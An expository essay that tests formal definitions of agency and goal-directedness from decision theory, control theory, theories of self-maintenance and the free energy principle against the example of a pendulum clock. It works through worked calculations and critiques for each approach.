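If the list of goals includes a suitable one, a clock can be classified as an agent. A clock ticks alternately at the left and right of the pendulum's swing. After the first tick, an observer records 100 more, all alternating. If a device can respond only to the side of its last tick, the formula that Orseau and colleagues use for devices estimates separately what follows a left tick and what follows a right tick, and gives the record a probability of 1/51², or 1/2,601. Suppose agents can have four goals: alternating, repeating, always ticking on the left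 and always ticking on the right. The formula for agents averages over all error rates from 0 to 100%. The goal of alternating fits the record perfectly and gives it a probability of 1/101. The goal of repeating gives the same probability, because an agent with that goal and an error rate of 100% would also alternate. The other two goals add almost nothing, so the average over all four is about ¼ × 2/101, or 1/202. The resulting probability that the clock is an agent is 93%.

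The agent description is favored because it has only one error rate to estimate, while the device description has two. This difference has little to do with agency. If the device description instead uses the same four patterns as rules, also with one error rate, the odds are exactly even. An undisturbed clock is thus a borderline case like the thermostat, since "change sides at every tick" is about as simple as "make the sides alternate".

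Disturbing the clock is enough to reject the 3° swing as its goal. Suppose a clock has a Q of 100 and can either push the pendulum or withhold the push in each cycle. After a knock that doubles the pendulum's energy, withholding the push would leave the energy closer to normal at the end of each of the next 55 cycles. The escapement pushes every time, so an agent that wanted the usual swing would have chosen wrongly in 55 of 100 cycles. Even if this were the only candidate goal, the behaviour would be about 6 × 10²⁸ times more probable for a device that always pushes than for an agent with that goal. As with the stone, the goal predicts where the motion will end up but not how it gets there.

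However, the device model predicts the record better than the agent model only when the agent is assigned that particular goal. A model of an agent that wants to push in every cycle would predict the record perfectly. Orseau and colleagues also leave out the design stance, which Dennett illustrated with a clock.

### Changing the link to the hands

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this method. First, when a system has only a few possible behaviours, no goal can describe them much more briefly than a list can, as the even odds for the clock illustrate. Second, the method uses only a system's actual behaviour. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly looks as if someone chose its size to stop the water, but its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

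"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they act, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Its main example is a mouse that chooses between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 90%. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chooses only 75% of the time. If it goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and if it goes left, its chance is 30%. Left would be the better choice if the experimenter usually put the cheese there, or if the ice were so slippery that the mouse usually ended up on the side it didn't choose. In either case, a mouse that had enough trials to learn about the change would change its policy.

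The full test has three steps.

1. The experimenter changes how one thing in the mouse's world works, keeps everything else fixed, and checks whether the mouse's policy changes.
2. The experimenter then makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. If the policy no longer responds to where the cheese is, the mouse had been responding because of what its choice could bring about, so the choice was a decision.
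3. To distinguish ends from means, the experimenter removes the effects of a possible goal. The mouse stops caring about the ice once its position makes no difference to whether it gets the cheese, so its position was only a means. Nothing in the model lies beyond the cheese, and its policy still responds to that, so the cheese is what it wants.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and learn about every change.

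In a clock, we could treat the pendulum's period as the decision and the accuracy of the hands as the goal. Suppose someone replaces a gear so that each swing moves the hands half as far. The pendulum would now need a period of one second to keep the right time, but its period stays at two seconds and the clock loses half an hour every hour, so it fails at the first step. The adaptive oscillator that learns the frequency of a signal fails at the second step, because it would learn the frequency even if its output were disconnected from everything.

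A clockmaker who knew about the new gear would have fitted a pendulum of 25 centimetres instead of a metre, because the period is proportional to the square root of the length. If an electric motor moved the hands and the pendulum had no effect on them, the clockmaker would have no reason to change its length. The pendulum's period therefore passes the test as a decision if the clockmaker is part of the system.

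Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that a thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. The thermostat doesn't adapt when a cooler replaces the heater, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, since the training process adapts to changes in the environment but the finished program, with its fixed policy, generally doesn't. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

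A good reason to include the making of a device is that explaining why pendulums of about a metre are so common in longcase clocks, or predicting what next year's clocks will look like, requires considering how clockmakers respond to errors. Including the making also distinguishes a clock from a bundle of candles that flickers by chance, since nobody adjusts the candles when the flicker has different effects.

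But the clockmaker passes the test without the clock, so the fact that they pass together is little evidence about the clock. A plumber who picks a rock to fit a pipe would pick a larger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together would count as an agent too. Any deliberately chosen object would pass this way. If the question is what a running clock will do, the test should exclude how the clock was made, because the clockmaker can no longer respond once it is running. Anyone who says a clock "passes" should therefore state whether the experimenter changed the gear in one finished clock or in all clocks still to be made.

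The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If a model of the clockmaker's work includes the speed of the hands but not their accuracy, the procedure will label speed as the clockmaker's goal. Kenton and colleagues accept this and call a choice of variables a "frame". They also note that Flint's idea of redirecting a system by a small change doesn't identify its decisions, because changing almost any part alters the outcome. In a clock, the driving weight, the oil and the gears all affect the outcome, but none of them adapts to its own effects.

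### Scoring ticks as choices

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to Dennett's idea that goals have to be useful for prediction, but replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. One of the team's objections to *Discovering Agents*, which two of them (Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt) also worked on, is that its procedure requires someone to label certain variables as mechanisms. Without those labels, the procedure finds no agent in a model of a mouse that is otherwise essentially identical.

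Their measure starts from a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number of points. A system can pursue U with more or less competence, so each level of competence needs its own prediction. For each average number of points that a policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. Such a maximum-entropy policy assumes nothing about the system beyond its success at U. The score is the advantage of the best of these predictions over pure guessing:

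MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log₂ π*(D | S) − log₂(1/k) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, and the maximum is over the maximum-entropy policies π*. D is a choice, S is what the choice can depend on, and k is the number of options. The sum runs over all choices, and E_π is the average over the system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the result in bits.

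Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on either side of a mouse that can see it. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is that it always will, and the score is the one bit this gains over guessing. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that outcome a probability of 80%, and the score is 0.28 bits. The score is zero for a mouse that moves at random and for any system measured against something it can't affect.

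In one experiment, a program had to cross a small grid to a goal without falling off a cliff. Its score was 37.8, in natural units, when the goal was a single square. With goals of two, three and four squares, the scores were lower, at 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, because more policies could succeed without really aiming at the goal. When the algorithm instead searched for a utility function that fitted the behaviour, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35. The program always headed for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the official one.

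Each of a clock's 100 ticks can be treated as a choice between left and right, with a utility function that gives one point each time the side changes. The maximum is 99 points. A policy that earns them all must alternate after the first tick but can start on either side, so the most random such policy tosses a coin for the first tick. It gains nothing over guessing on the first tick and one bit on each of the other 99, so the clock scores 99 bits, or 0.99 bits per tick. It would score a full bit per tick only if the utility function also specified the first side, because only one sequence would then be the best.

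This is almost the highest score that 100 two-way choices allow. The score depends on which ticks the model lists as options, whether or not the clock could physically produce them. A real pendulum can't tick on the left twice in a row, so if the model lists only the physically possible ticks, each "choice" has one option and the score is zero. A broken device that ticked on the left every time would also score 99 bits against the same utility function, because the measure gives the same score to policies that earn the fewest possible points and policies that earn the most. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make scores like the broken device's negative.

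Under a different utility function that gives a single point for changing sides at least once in 100 ticks, the clock scores close to zero, because almost any behaviour would earn the point. Under the original function, the clock's score falls to 0.53 bits for each tick after the first if it repeats a side once in every ten ticks.

The choice of target variables matters more. MacDermott and colleagues warn that if utility can be any function of a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. They recommend measuring goal-directedness towards variables that exclude the actions. Making a clock's utility depend only on the final position of its hands does not lower its score, because the escapement moves the hands each time the pendulum crosses to the other side, so their position records the number of changes. A utility function with one point for each step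 forward gives the clock the same 99 bits as before.

The clock scores less easily as a device that tries to show the right time. Suppose that each minute it either advances its minute hand by one minute or leaves it still, and that the dial is either right or a minute fast before each choice. The utility function gives one point if the dial is right afterwards, so the hand should advance if the dial was right and stay still if it was fast. An ordinary clock always advances the hand. Its score in bits per minute depends on how often the dial was right beforehand and on whether the model allows the choice to depend on the dial's error.

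| Dial already right | Choice can depend on the error | Choice can't depend on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of the time | 0.53 | 1 |
| Always | 1 | 1 |

The clock behaves identically in every row, but its score rises because someone has set it more accurately. A clock that reads a time signal and waits when it is fast scores a full bit in every row of the middle column. MacDermott and colleagues list the score's sensitivity to circumstances as a limitation, and suggest applying the measure after interventions like those Kenton's group uses. Here, that means starting the clock with the dial wrong half the time. The ordinary clock then scores zero for showing the right time, although it still scores 99 bits for alternating its ticks.

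### Goals that fit anything

A goal that describes what a system does will always predict it well. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°, and can be described as having that goal. A rock could be described as having the goal of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. A utility function that assigns zero to everything also fits every system, because it makes all actions equally good.

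In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) pair a system with an environment and a condition for success. They call the system's policy optimal if no other policy has a better chance of succeeding at least once. They prove that a policy is deterministic exactly when it is the only optimal policy for some environment and success condition. A perfectly regular clock is deterministic, so there is an environment and a success condition for which only its behaviour is optimal.

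Such a goal is easy to construct. Suppose an inspector secretly selects one tick, the first with probability ½, the second with ¼, the third with ⅛ and so on, and a device succeeds if the selected tick is on the correct side in the repeating sequence left, right. The clock is certain to succeed. A device that gets only the third tick wrong succeeds with probability ⅞, and any other error also lowers the probability of success. The same construction works for any fixed sequence of ticks, even one that serves no purpose.

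The theorem therefore separates deterministic systems from random ones, but not agents from clocks. Even the first distinction depends on allowing every possible policy. If success means that two ticks fall on different sides, a device with no memory that ticks on the left with probability a each time succeeds with probability 2a(1 − a). This is greatest when a is ½, so the only optimal device of this kind is one that tosses a fair coin. McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone can, in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents just by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), they ascribe to a system states that combine features of beliefs and desires. The clock's imaginary inspector is such a combination, since it contains both an expectation about which tick will matter and a standard for that tick.

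Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, look at internal states instead of behaviour. An interpretation map assigns to each physical state of a machine a belief, expressed as probabilities for some hidden variable. The map must be consistent, meaning that when an input changes the machine's state, the belief assigned to the new state is the one Bayes's rule gives when the old belief is updated on that input.

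Suppose the hidden variable is the position of a second pendulum that swings exactly in step with the clock's. One can interpret each position of the clock's pendulum as certainty that the hidden one is in the same place. This interpretation works while the clock runs undisturbed, but fails if someone catches the clock's pendulum and holds it for half a second. Catching it gives no information about the hidden pendulum, so a Bayesian reasoner would still expect the hidden pendulum to keep time, but the clock's state now represents a position half a second behind.

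Consistency alone still excludes very little. For example, one can assign every state of a rock the same belief about something fixed that the rock's inputs carry no information about. This assignment is consistent because Bayes's rule never requires the belief to change. The test is informative only if one specifies what the beliefs are about before checking the map from states to beliefs, just as one has to choose a utility function before calculating a score.

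A common remedy is to prefer simple goals. Consider a device that replays a recording of 100 coin tosses as left and right ticks. A utility function that gives one point for each tick matching the recording would give the device 100 bits, one more than the clock scored for alternating. But writing down that function takes about 100 bits, so the device scores about zero once the function's length is subtracted. Alternation is much easier to describe. Even if its description took 20 bits, the clock would still score 79. A complexity penalty therefore cancels the device's score but leaves the clock with most of its own.

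Jonathan Bennett suggests a different remedy, which he calls the unity condition, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensations. These activities share the goal of getting food, but probably no physiological feature that distinguishes them from the animal's other activities. Bennett contrasts this with Dennett's claim that a thermostat closes its switch because it perceives that the room is too cold, wants it warmer and thinks that closing the switch will help. The thermostat always responds in the same way, and its mechanism already explains everything that these beliefs and desires would.

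The unity condition excludes the clock because every push comes from a tooth slipping past a pallet at a fixed angle. The escapement therefore already accounts for every push that a goal of keeping up the swing would group together. Pendulum clocks, water clocks and quartz watches keep time by quite different mechanisms, and a goal does unite them, but it belongs to their designers. Applying the condition also requires judging when two mechanisms count as different, and Bennett ties that judgement partly to what interests the observer.

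Abel and colleagues think that some choice of this kind is unavoidable. They start from a common account of agency in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system has each of these properties depends on a reference frame, meaning a set of prior choices about how to apply the terms. A running clock illustrates this dependence for the last three properties.

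| Property | A frame in which the clock has it | A frame in which the clock lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its own actions | The driving weight belongs to the system | Only the pendulum does, and the escapement pushes it |
| Goal | Any utility function that fits will do | The goal must also predict what happens after a disturbance |
| Adaptivity | Any response to an input counts, such as a later push when the pendulum is late | Only a change in the rule for pushing counts |

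Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, without a formal proof, that the choice of frame is arbitrary. They leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They mention one candidate, choosing the frame that predicts or explains best, which would be a return to Dennett's approach.

Calling the choice of frame arbitrary may be too strong for the clock. The frame determines whether one calls the pendulum adaptive, but it doesn't affect what happens when someone replaces a gear and the hands go at half speed while the pendulum keeps its period. What one wants to predict also gives a reason to prefer one frame. An owner who wants to know whether a clock will correct its hands after a knock should use a frame in which correcting them counts as adaptation and ticking doesn't. A fair comparison between a clock and a robot has to use the same frame for both.

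### Controllers with an oscillator inside

One could also require an agent to contain a model of its surroundings. Control theory makes this idea precise with the internal model principle, which *Regulation without calibration* (2025) calls a pillar of the field. Under this principle, for linear systems whose rules don't change over time, a feedback controller can regulate an uncertain system exactly only if it includes a model of the outside signals it has to deal with. To cope with a constant disturbance, for example, it needs a part that can hold a constant value. *Data-enabled Predictive Repetitive Control* (2024) applies the principle to disturbances that repeat after a fixed period, where the controller has to include the process that generates the repetition, which is an oscillator.

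A small example shows why. Let x be an unwanted movement that a machine's regular shaking, sin ωt, causes in a table:

x' = −x + u + sin ωt,

where u is the controller's push. Without a controller, and with ω = 1, the table moves back and forth with an amplitude of 0.71. A simple controller pushes against the movement in proportion to its size, so that u = −9x. This cuts the amplitude to 0.10, but no controller of this kind can reduce it to zero, because it stops pushing when x is zero and the shaking then moves the table again.

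Now let u = −v, where v is a quantity inside the controller that obeys

v'' + ω²v = x'.

This is the equation of a frictionless pendulum, except that the table's movement drives it. The table settles at x = 0 from every starting state. Once there, it no longer drives v, which continues as v = sin ωt and exactly cancels the shaking. Anything that does this has to keep producing a rhythm without an error to respond to, and that requires an oscillator. (A controller that measured the shaking directly could copy it instead, but it would have to know exactly how the table responds.)

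The oscillator inside the controller must also have the right frequency. If its frequency is 1% too low, an oscillation with an amplitude of about 0.02 remains. *Regulation without calibration* examines how far one can relax the need for accurate calibration while still respecting the principle.

Requiring agents to contain models doesn't exclude oscillators, because an oscillator is the appropriate model of periodic surroundings. A clock's hands follow the Earth's daily rotation closely enough to be useful, and a clock could supply the rhythm for a controller in such surroundings.

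*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) weakens the requirement further by proving a version of the principle in which the model represents the full system, including the controller, instead of only the environment. The proof assumes that the controller runs by itself once the system is in its target set. This assumption fails if noise keeps pushing the system towards the edge of the set, because the controller must then keep reacting. An undisturbed clock in its usual swing runs by itself, and the state of its pendulum is enough to predict what the pendulum will do next, so in a very broad sense the clock contains a model of itself. But the clock has nothing that corresponds to the x' in the controller's equation, since the error on its dial has no effect on the pendulum.

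## Self-maintenance and adaptive regulation

Some philosophers and biologists think goals come from self-maintenance. In their view, a system has goals of its own only if it has to act to stay in existence, and its actions succeed when they help it do so. A bacterium has to act in this way, because it starves if it keeps swimming away from its food. A weight-driven clock does not, because it keeps ticking as long as its weight has room to fall, even if it shows the wrong time.

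### What a flame does for itself

*The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2009) starts by distinguishing two ways something can last. An atom lasts because breaking it up takes energy, and it stays intact even in complete isolation. A candle flame lasts only while fuel and oxygen flow through it, so it goes out in a sealed jar.

The flame helps maintain this flow. Its heat melts the wax, which then climbs the wick and turns to vapour. The hot gas rises, carrying away waste and drawing in fresh air, and the burning keeps the temperature high enough for burning to continue. Bickhard calls such a process self-maintenant. Whatever helps the process continue serves a function for it, so the draught serves a function for the flame.

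This is still far from a goal. As *Living systems* points out, nobody says that a flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve its existence. Bickhard explains that a flame can only burn, and can do nothing else if the wax runs out. He contrasts it with Donald Campbell's example of a bacterium that keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises and tumbles when the concentration falls. Bickhard calls the bacterium recursively self-maintenant, because it keeps up its ability to maintain itself when conditions change. He treats the flame and the bacterium as low steps on a long scale of autonomy.

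To count as recursive self-maintenance, a change of behaviour has to compensate for the change in conditions. When a bacterium is moving away from sugar, tumbling points it in a new direction, which may lead back to the sugar. A flame can switch from steady burning to flickering when the air is rich in oxygen, but the flicker doesn't compensate for any danger that the extra oxygen brings.

The metal parts of a pendulum clock last without a supply of energy, as an atom does, but its swing needs one, as a flame does. If someone unhooks the weight from a clock with a Q of 10,000, the swing shrinks from 3° to 2° in about 43 minutes and is then too small to release the escapement. The swing also helps sustain itself, because the pendulum has to reach the release angle before a tooth of the escape wheel can push it. Bickhard's first definition, taken literally, therefore covers the swing.

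But the swing does much less to sustain itself than the flame does. It only times the release of energy, and the clockmaker provided the pendulum, wheels and escapement. These parts remain when the swing dies away, so someone can restart the clock years later by winding it. When a flame goes out, only the candle is left. The clock also has no second way of keeping itself going, such as pushing harder in thick oil or rewinding its own weight.

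Bickhard's account of function doesn't depend on how a thing came about. He argues against the view that an organ's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for. If an exact molecular copy of a zoo lion appeared out of nowhere, its heart would have no function on that view, although it would pump blood just as well. On Bickhard's account, a clock that formed by chance would be treated the same as one made in a workshop. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, counted a device's makers as part of the system.

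### Parts that produce one another

The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio also require a self-maintaining system to have closure of constraints, meaning that its constraints depend on one another for their upkeep. They define a constraint as something that channels a process without being used up while the process lasts, as a pipe channels water. In a clock, the escapement constrains the fall of the weight. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes a closely related idea, organisational closure, in which a system's operations maintain and modify the organisation that produces them.

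A bacterium meets the requirement. Its membrane holds its enzymes together, and the enzymes make the materials for the membrane and for more enzymes. Turnover in living cells can be very fast. By one estimate, the slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its whole outer membrane in 4 to 10 minutes.

In a clock, dependence runs in one direction. The hands depend on the wheels, the wheels on the weight, and the weight on the owner who winds it. Every tick wears the pallets down slightly, and the pendulum's swing doesn't repair them.

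The flame is an intermediate case. The rising gas draws oxygen to the burning vapour, and the burning keeps the gas rising, so the pattern of flow maintains itself. Moreno and Mossio regard structures like this as maintaining only one constraint, whereas closure requires several that maintain each other. The wick is another constraint, but the flame gradually burns it away instead of producing it. Terrence Deacon's "autogen", a hypothetical system much simpler than a cell, comes closer to closure. Its molecules speed up one another's production, and one by-product assembles into a shell that holds them together.

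A clock does little to maintain its own parts, but the usual description of it leaves this out. *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (2023) uses a glider in the Game of Life to distinguish several kinds of fragility. Each kind depends on which aspects of a system are fixed by its definition, and which emerge and can fall apart without upkeep. The pendulum's equation of motion fixes the rod, the pivot and the escapement, so only the swing can be lost. A state space of angles and velocities can show whether the swing recovers, but not whether anything rebuilds the clock. Flint's definition can therefore treat a clock and a cell alike if the state space leaves out how their parts came to be there.

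The biologist Stuart Kauffman asked what a physical system must be to act on its own behalf. He tentatively answered that it must reproduce and perform a thermodynamic work cycle, a series of steps that does work and returns the machinery to its starting state. A steam engine performs such a cycle, even though it uses up its fuel. So does a running clock, powered by a raised weight instead of fuel. The cycle is easiest to see when the clock strikes the hour, because a falling weight lifts a hammer, the hammer hits the bell, and the mechanism is ready to lift the hammer again.

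A clock, however, doesn't reproduce. A flame reproduces in a simple way when it lights another candle, but a steady flame has no cycle. A flickering flame sends up a puff of hot gas several times a second and returns to nearly the same state, so it might qualify on a generous reading. The mule is an awkward case for Kauffman because it can't reproduce but looks for food on its own behalf as much as a horse does. He could reply that the mule's cells reproduce.

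| Requirement | Clock | Steady flame | Flickering flame | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps keep up its own conditions | Only the swing, by timing the pushes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switches means to compensate for a change | No | No | No | Yes |
| Constraints maintain one another | No | One maintains itself | One maintains itself | Yes |
| Performs a work cycle | Yes | No | Perhaps | Yes |
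| Reproduces | No | Can light another candle | Can light another candle | Yes |

Both flames rank above the clock by most of these standards, although the clock is by far the most precise oscillator in the table. The flicker adds almost nothing to the flame's ranking. If it is only an instability of the rising air, it does not help keep the flame burning.

The clock keeps precise time partly because it does not rebuild itself. If a one-metre pendulum constantly replaced its own material, as a cell does, it would have to keep its length constant to within about 0.02 millimetres for the clock to stay within a second a day.

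A flow of energy is not enough by itself to give a system goals. Rod Swenson has proposed that physical systems take whichever available path uses up differences in energy fastest, and that the striving of living things grows out of this tendency. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, object that this makes every structure sustained by an energy flow end-directed, including the convection cells in a heated liquid. They add that an organism often does better by conserving energy, since using it all up as fast as possible would kill it.

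By that standard, the clock does better than the flame. Its escapement slows the weight's fall to a metre a week, whereas a candle burns as fast as its wick and the air allow. But the clock doesn't adjust its energy use to its circumstances, and it ticks at the same rate even when the weight has almost reached the bottom.

Froese and colleagues also require that being directed at an end make a measurable difference to behaviour, beyond what the physical account of the body already explains. They argue that neither Swenson's theory nor Deacon's autogen meets this requirement. They suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that directedness shows up as extra unpredictability in the body's processes. This would have to be more than irregularity, since a badly made clock is less predictable than a good one but no more goal-directed.

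### A robot that does not maintain itself

These criteria seem to deny agency to some machines that pursue goals very well. Flint's robot, which lifts a ball over a barrier, doesn't maintain itself any more than a clock does if its parts are factory-made and its owner charges its battery.

A torpedo makes the problem worse because it destroys itself when it succeeds, so self-maintenance can't be what makes hitting a ship its goal. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, mention the argument that a heat-seeking missile's purpose is intrinsic and doesn't depend on what its designers consciously intended. Some animals raise the same difficulty as the torpedo, such as honeybees, which usually die after stinging a mammal.

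Someone who bases goals on self-maintenance can answer that the sting protects the colony, which maintains itself. The torpedo's goal would similarly belong to the people who launched it. This is a reasonable account of whose interests are at stake, but it doesn't explain why the torpedo, unlike a stone, corrects its course when the ship turns, which was the difference that interested Rosenblueth and colleagues.

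Another answer is that a robot can maintain itself to some extent. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery is low changes its activity to keep itself going, much like Bickhard's bacterium. But so does a clock with an electric motor that detects when the weight is near the bottom and rewinds it. Few people would say that the motor makes the clock an agent.

Requiring closure of constraints as well excludes the rewinding clock, since neither the motor nor the escapement makes parts for the other. It also excludes every robot that can't manufacture its own parts, however well it plans. The requirement is therefore too strict if "agent" means something that can reach a goal in unfamiliar surroundings. The self-maintenance criteria are better suited to a narrower use of the word, for things whose continued existence depends on what they do, and they don't explain what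 makes a robot's behaviour goal-directed.

### Persistence as the avoidance of surprise

The free energy principle, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, also starts from persistence, but it doesn't require a system to rebuild itself. It describes a persisting system by the states it is usually in. A fish is usually in water, and a healthy person's body is usually near 37 °C. If a state has probability p for a given kind of system, its surprise is −ln p, so less probable states are more surprising. A system that stays in its usual states keeps its average surprise low over time.

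An organism can't directly check how probable its situation is. The theory therefore uses a quantity called variational free energy, which is never less than the surprise:

F = −ln P(o | m) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o, m)].

Here o is what the system observes, s is the hidden state of the world that caused it, and m is a generative model, a set of probabilities for how hidden states produce observations. Q is the system's current belief about s. The first term is the surprise of the observation. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from the belief that Bayes's rule would give, and is zero only if the two are the same.

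Suppose an animal's model gives an 80% chance of being in the shade. Its skin feels cool 90% of the time in the shade and 10% of the time in the sun. The model then gives a 74% chance of feeling cool and a 26% chance of feeling warm. One day the animal feels warm.

| What the animal does | Free energy |
|---|---|
| Goes on believing that it is 80% likely to be in the shade | 1.86 |
| Lowers this belief to 31%, as Bayes's rule requires | 1.35 |
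| Moves, feels cool and updates its belief again | 0.30 |

Changing a belief can reduce free energy only down to the surprise of the present observation. To reduce it further, the animal has to act so that it observes something less surprising. This combined account of perception and action is called active inference. Its "free energy" is a measure of information, not the physical energy that drives a clock.

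A clock also has usual states, so the principle raises the same worry as Flint's definition, that it includes too much. According to *Bayesian mechanics of self-organising systems* (2023), work on the principle suggests that the steady state of any system that interacts sparsely with its environment can be treated as inference about that environment.

The averaged van der Pol oscillator shows how little this may add to convergence. Suppose weak random noise disturbs it equally in every direction, adding a variance of 2D per unit of time to each coordinate. In the long run, the surprise of a state is

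(m/32D)(r² − 4)² + a constant.

This is the function V from the discussion of objectives, rescaled and shifted. With m = 0.1 and D = 0.001, a state with an amplitude of 2.5 is about seven million times less probable than one on the limit cycle. The oscillator's surprise falls on average as it returns to its limit cycle, but only because surprise is defined by where the oscillator spends its time.

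### Two clocks on a beam

In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) start from the Markov blanket, a set of states that separates the inside of a system from the outside. The blanket consists of sensory states, which the outside influences, and active states, through which the inside influences the outside. Given the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives no further information about the inside. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that one can think of any system with such a blanket as a rudimentary "agent" that optimizes the evidence for its own existence. They admit that this includes coupled pendulums, such as Huygens's clocks, which nobody would readily call autonomous.

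When two clocks hang from a movable beam, each affects the other only by moving the beam, so the beam is their Markov blanket. If someone holds the beam still, the clocks no longer synchronize. Once they have synchronized, an observer can infer the position of one pendulum from the position of the other. If the observer can tell a clock's phase to a hundredth of a cycle, looking at one clock gives about 6.6 bits of information about the other. In this sense, each clock is a model of the other. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this *mere active inference*.

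This kind of information isn't enough, even for mere active inference. Two clocks in different houses, set by the same time signal, can carry as much information about each other without interacting. The beam matters because it lets the clocks influence each other, not just because their positions are correlated.

In *adaptive active inference*, a system can change how it interacts with its surroundings, and it chooses actions by inferring what each would lead to. Kirchhoff and colleagues imagine pendulums that can jump from one beam to another. An adaptive pendulum would look for beams whose tiny movements reveal other pendulums. Similarly, an animal that can't swim has to act before it falls into a river, by keeping away from the bank. A real clock can't leave a motionless beam for a more informative one.

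They add that adaptive systems may paradoxically end up like Huygens's pendulums, in a world so predictable that there is nothing left to decide. Their example is the sea squirt, which attaches itself to a suitable spot and then digests its own brain.

Part of their explanation of the difference is weak. They say that the pendulums respond only to present conditions, whereas organisms draw on their past and anticipate the future. But an animal's memories and expectations are part of its present physical state, so its next state depends on its present state and surroundings just as a pendulum's does. The difference must be that the animal's present state contains something that distinguishes the likely results of several possible actions.

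That requirement is hard to apply to the bacterium. Kirchhoff and colleagues present adaptive active inference as a feature of living systems in general, but a bacterium can follow a rule such as "tumble when the sugar gets thinner" without forecasting what tumbling will achieve. If we say that evolution built the forecast into the rule, we must also say that a thermostat's designer built a forecast into the rule that switches the heater on. If such built-in forecasts don't count, the bacterium is adaptive by Bickhard's account but may perform only mere active inference.

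Another objection is that Markov blankets rank clocks above flames, which is the reverse of their order by self-maintenance. Friston has denied that a candle flame has a Markov blanket, because its particles are always changing. Critics reply that a cell's membrane also constantly exchanges its material, so in this respect cells are much more like flames than like pendulums. A cell's boundary falls apart if the cell stops renewing it, whereas the beam that couples two clocks remains after they run down and can couple them again.

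The philosopher Hans Jonas made a similar point against cybernetics in 1953. He wrote that an organism exists only by keeping going, while a feedback mechanism exists even at rest. Kirchhoff and colleagues try to connect the two approaches by describing self-production statistically, as the upkeep of a Markov blanket. This connection doesn't hold in general, because the clocks' beam is a Markov blanket that neither clock produces or repairs.

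One could reconcile the two approaches by saying that they describe different things. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* takes this view of the various stances on living systems, treating each as an incomplete abstraction. This is reasonable if a Markov blanket is just a convenient way to model a particular behaviour, such as the regulation of body temperature. But it doesn't support the claim that having a Markov blanket makes something a rudimentary agent.

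### A governor that seems to predict

The steam-engine governor raises the question of whether a generative model belongs to the system at all. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) treats the governor as an agent that predicts the angle of its own arms, which is surprising because philosophers often use the governor as an example of control without internal representation.

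Let ψ be the angle of the arms that carry the governor's spinning weights, and ψ₀ the angle at which they settle under a given load. Baltieri and colleagues assume that the governor's model expects the angle to return to ψ₀ extremely quickly. Its belief about the angle is then fixed at ψ₀, and the part of the free energy that action can change is

F = ½π(ψ − ψ₀)²,

where π is the precision, or how much weight the model gives to the error. If the action a changes in the direction that reduces F, and the effect of a on ψ is a constant c, then

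a' = −cπ(ψ − ψ₀).

An ordinary mechanical analysis of the engine near its steady speed gives

ω' = −(k/I) sin ψ₀ (ψ − ψ₀),

where ω is the engine's speed, I its flywheel's resistance to changes in speed, and k a constant that relates the arms to the engine's torque. Choosing π = k/I and c = sin ψ₀ makes the two equations identical. The governor therefore behaves as if it were minimizing its prediction error.

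The match is less impressive than it sounds because the constants could be chosen freely. Baltieri and colleagues likewise treat the generative model as a scientist's useful description of the governor. They say that looking for the model inside the governor would be a category mistake, because the noise and the very fast return are assumptions that an observer makes. They also note that one could treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

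The governor's supposed expectation also changes with the load. In their equations, the steady speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the load, so a 10% heavier load slows the engine by about 4.7%. The angle ψ₀ changes too, and the governor now "expects" the slower speed. An engineer would call this drop in speed a regulation error. Similarly, a clock in thick oil would "expect" a narrower swing.

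Defenders of the free energy principle can accept all this and still use the principle to compare systems. But they can't show that something is an agent just by giving a free energy description of it. They need a reason to attribute one kind of model to it rather than another.

### How far ahead a model reaches

Beni and Friston offer such a reason. They propose grading goal-directedness by the temporal depth of a system's generative model, meaning how far the model extends into the past and future. They build on the biologist Ernst Mayr, who distinguished several meanings of goal-directedness, from physical processes that follow natural laws to deliberate behaviour such as a coordinated hunt by lionesses.

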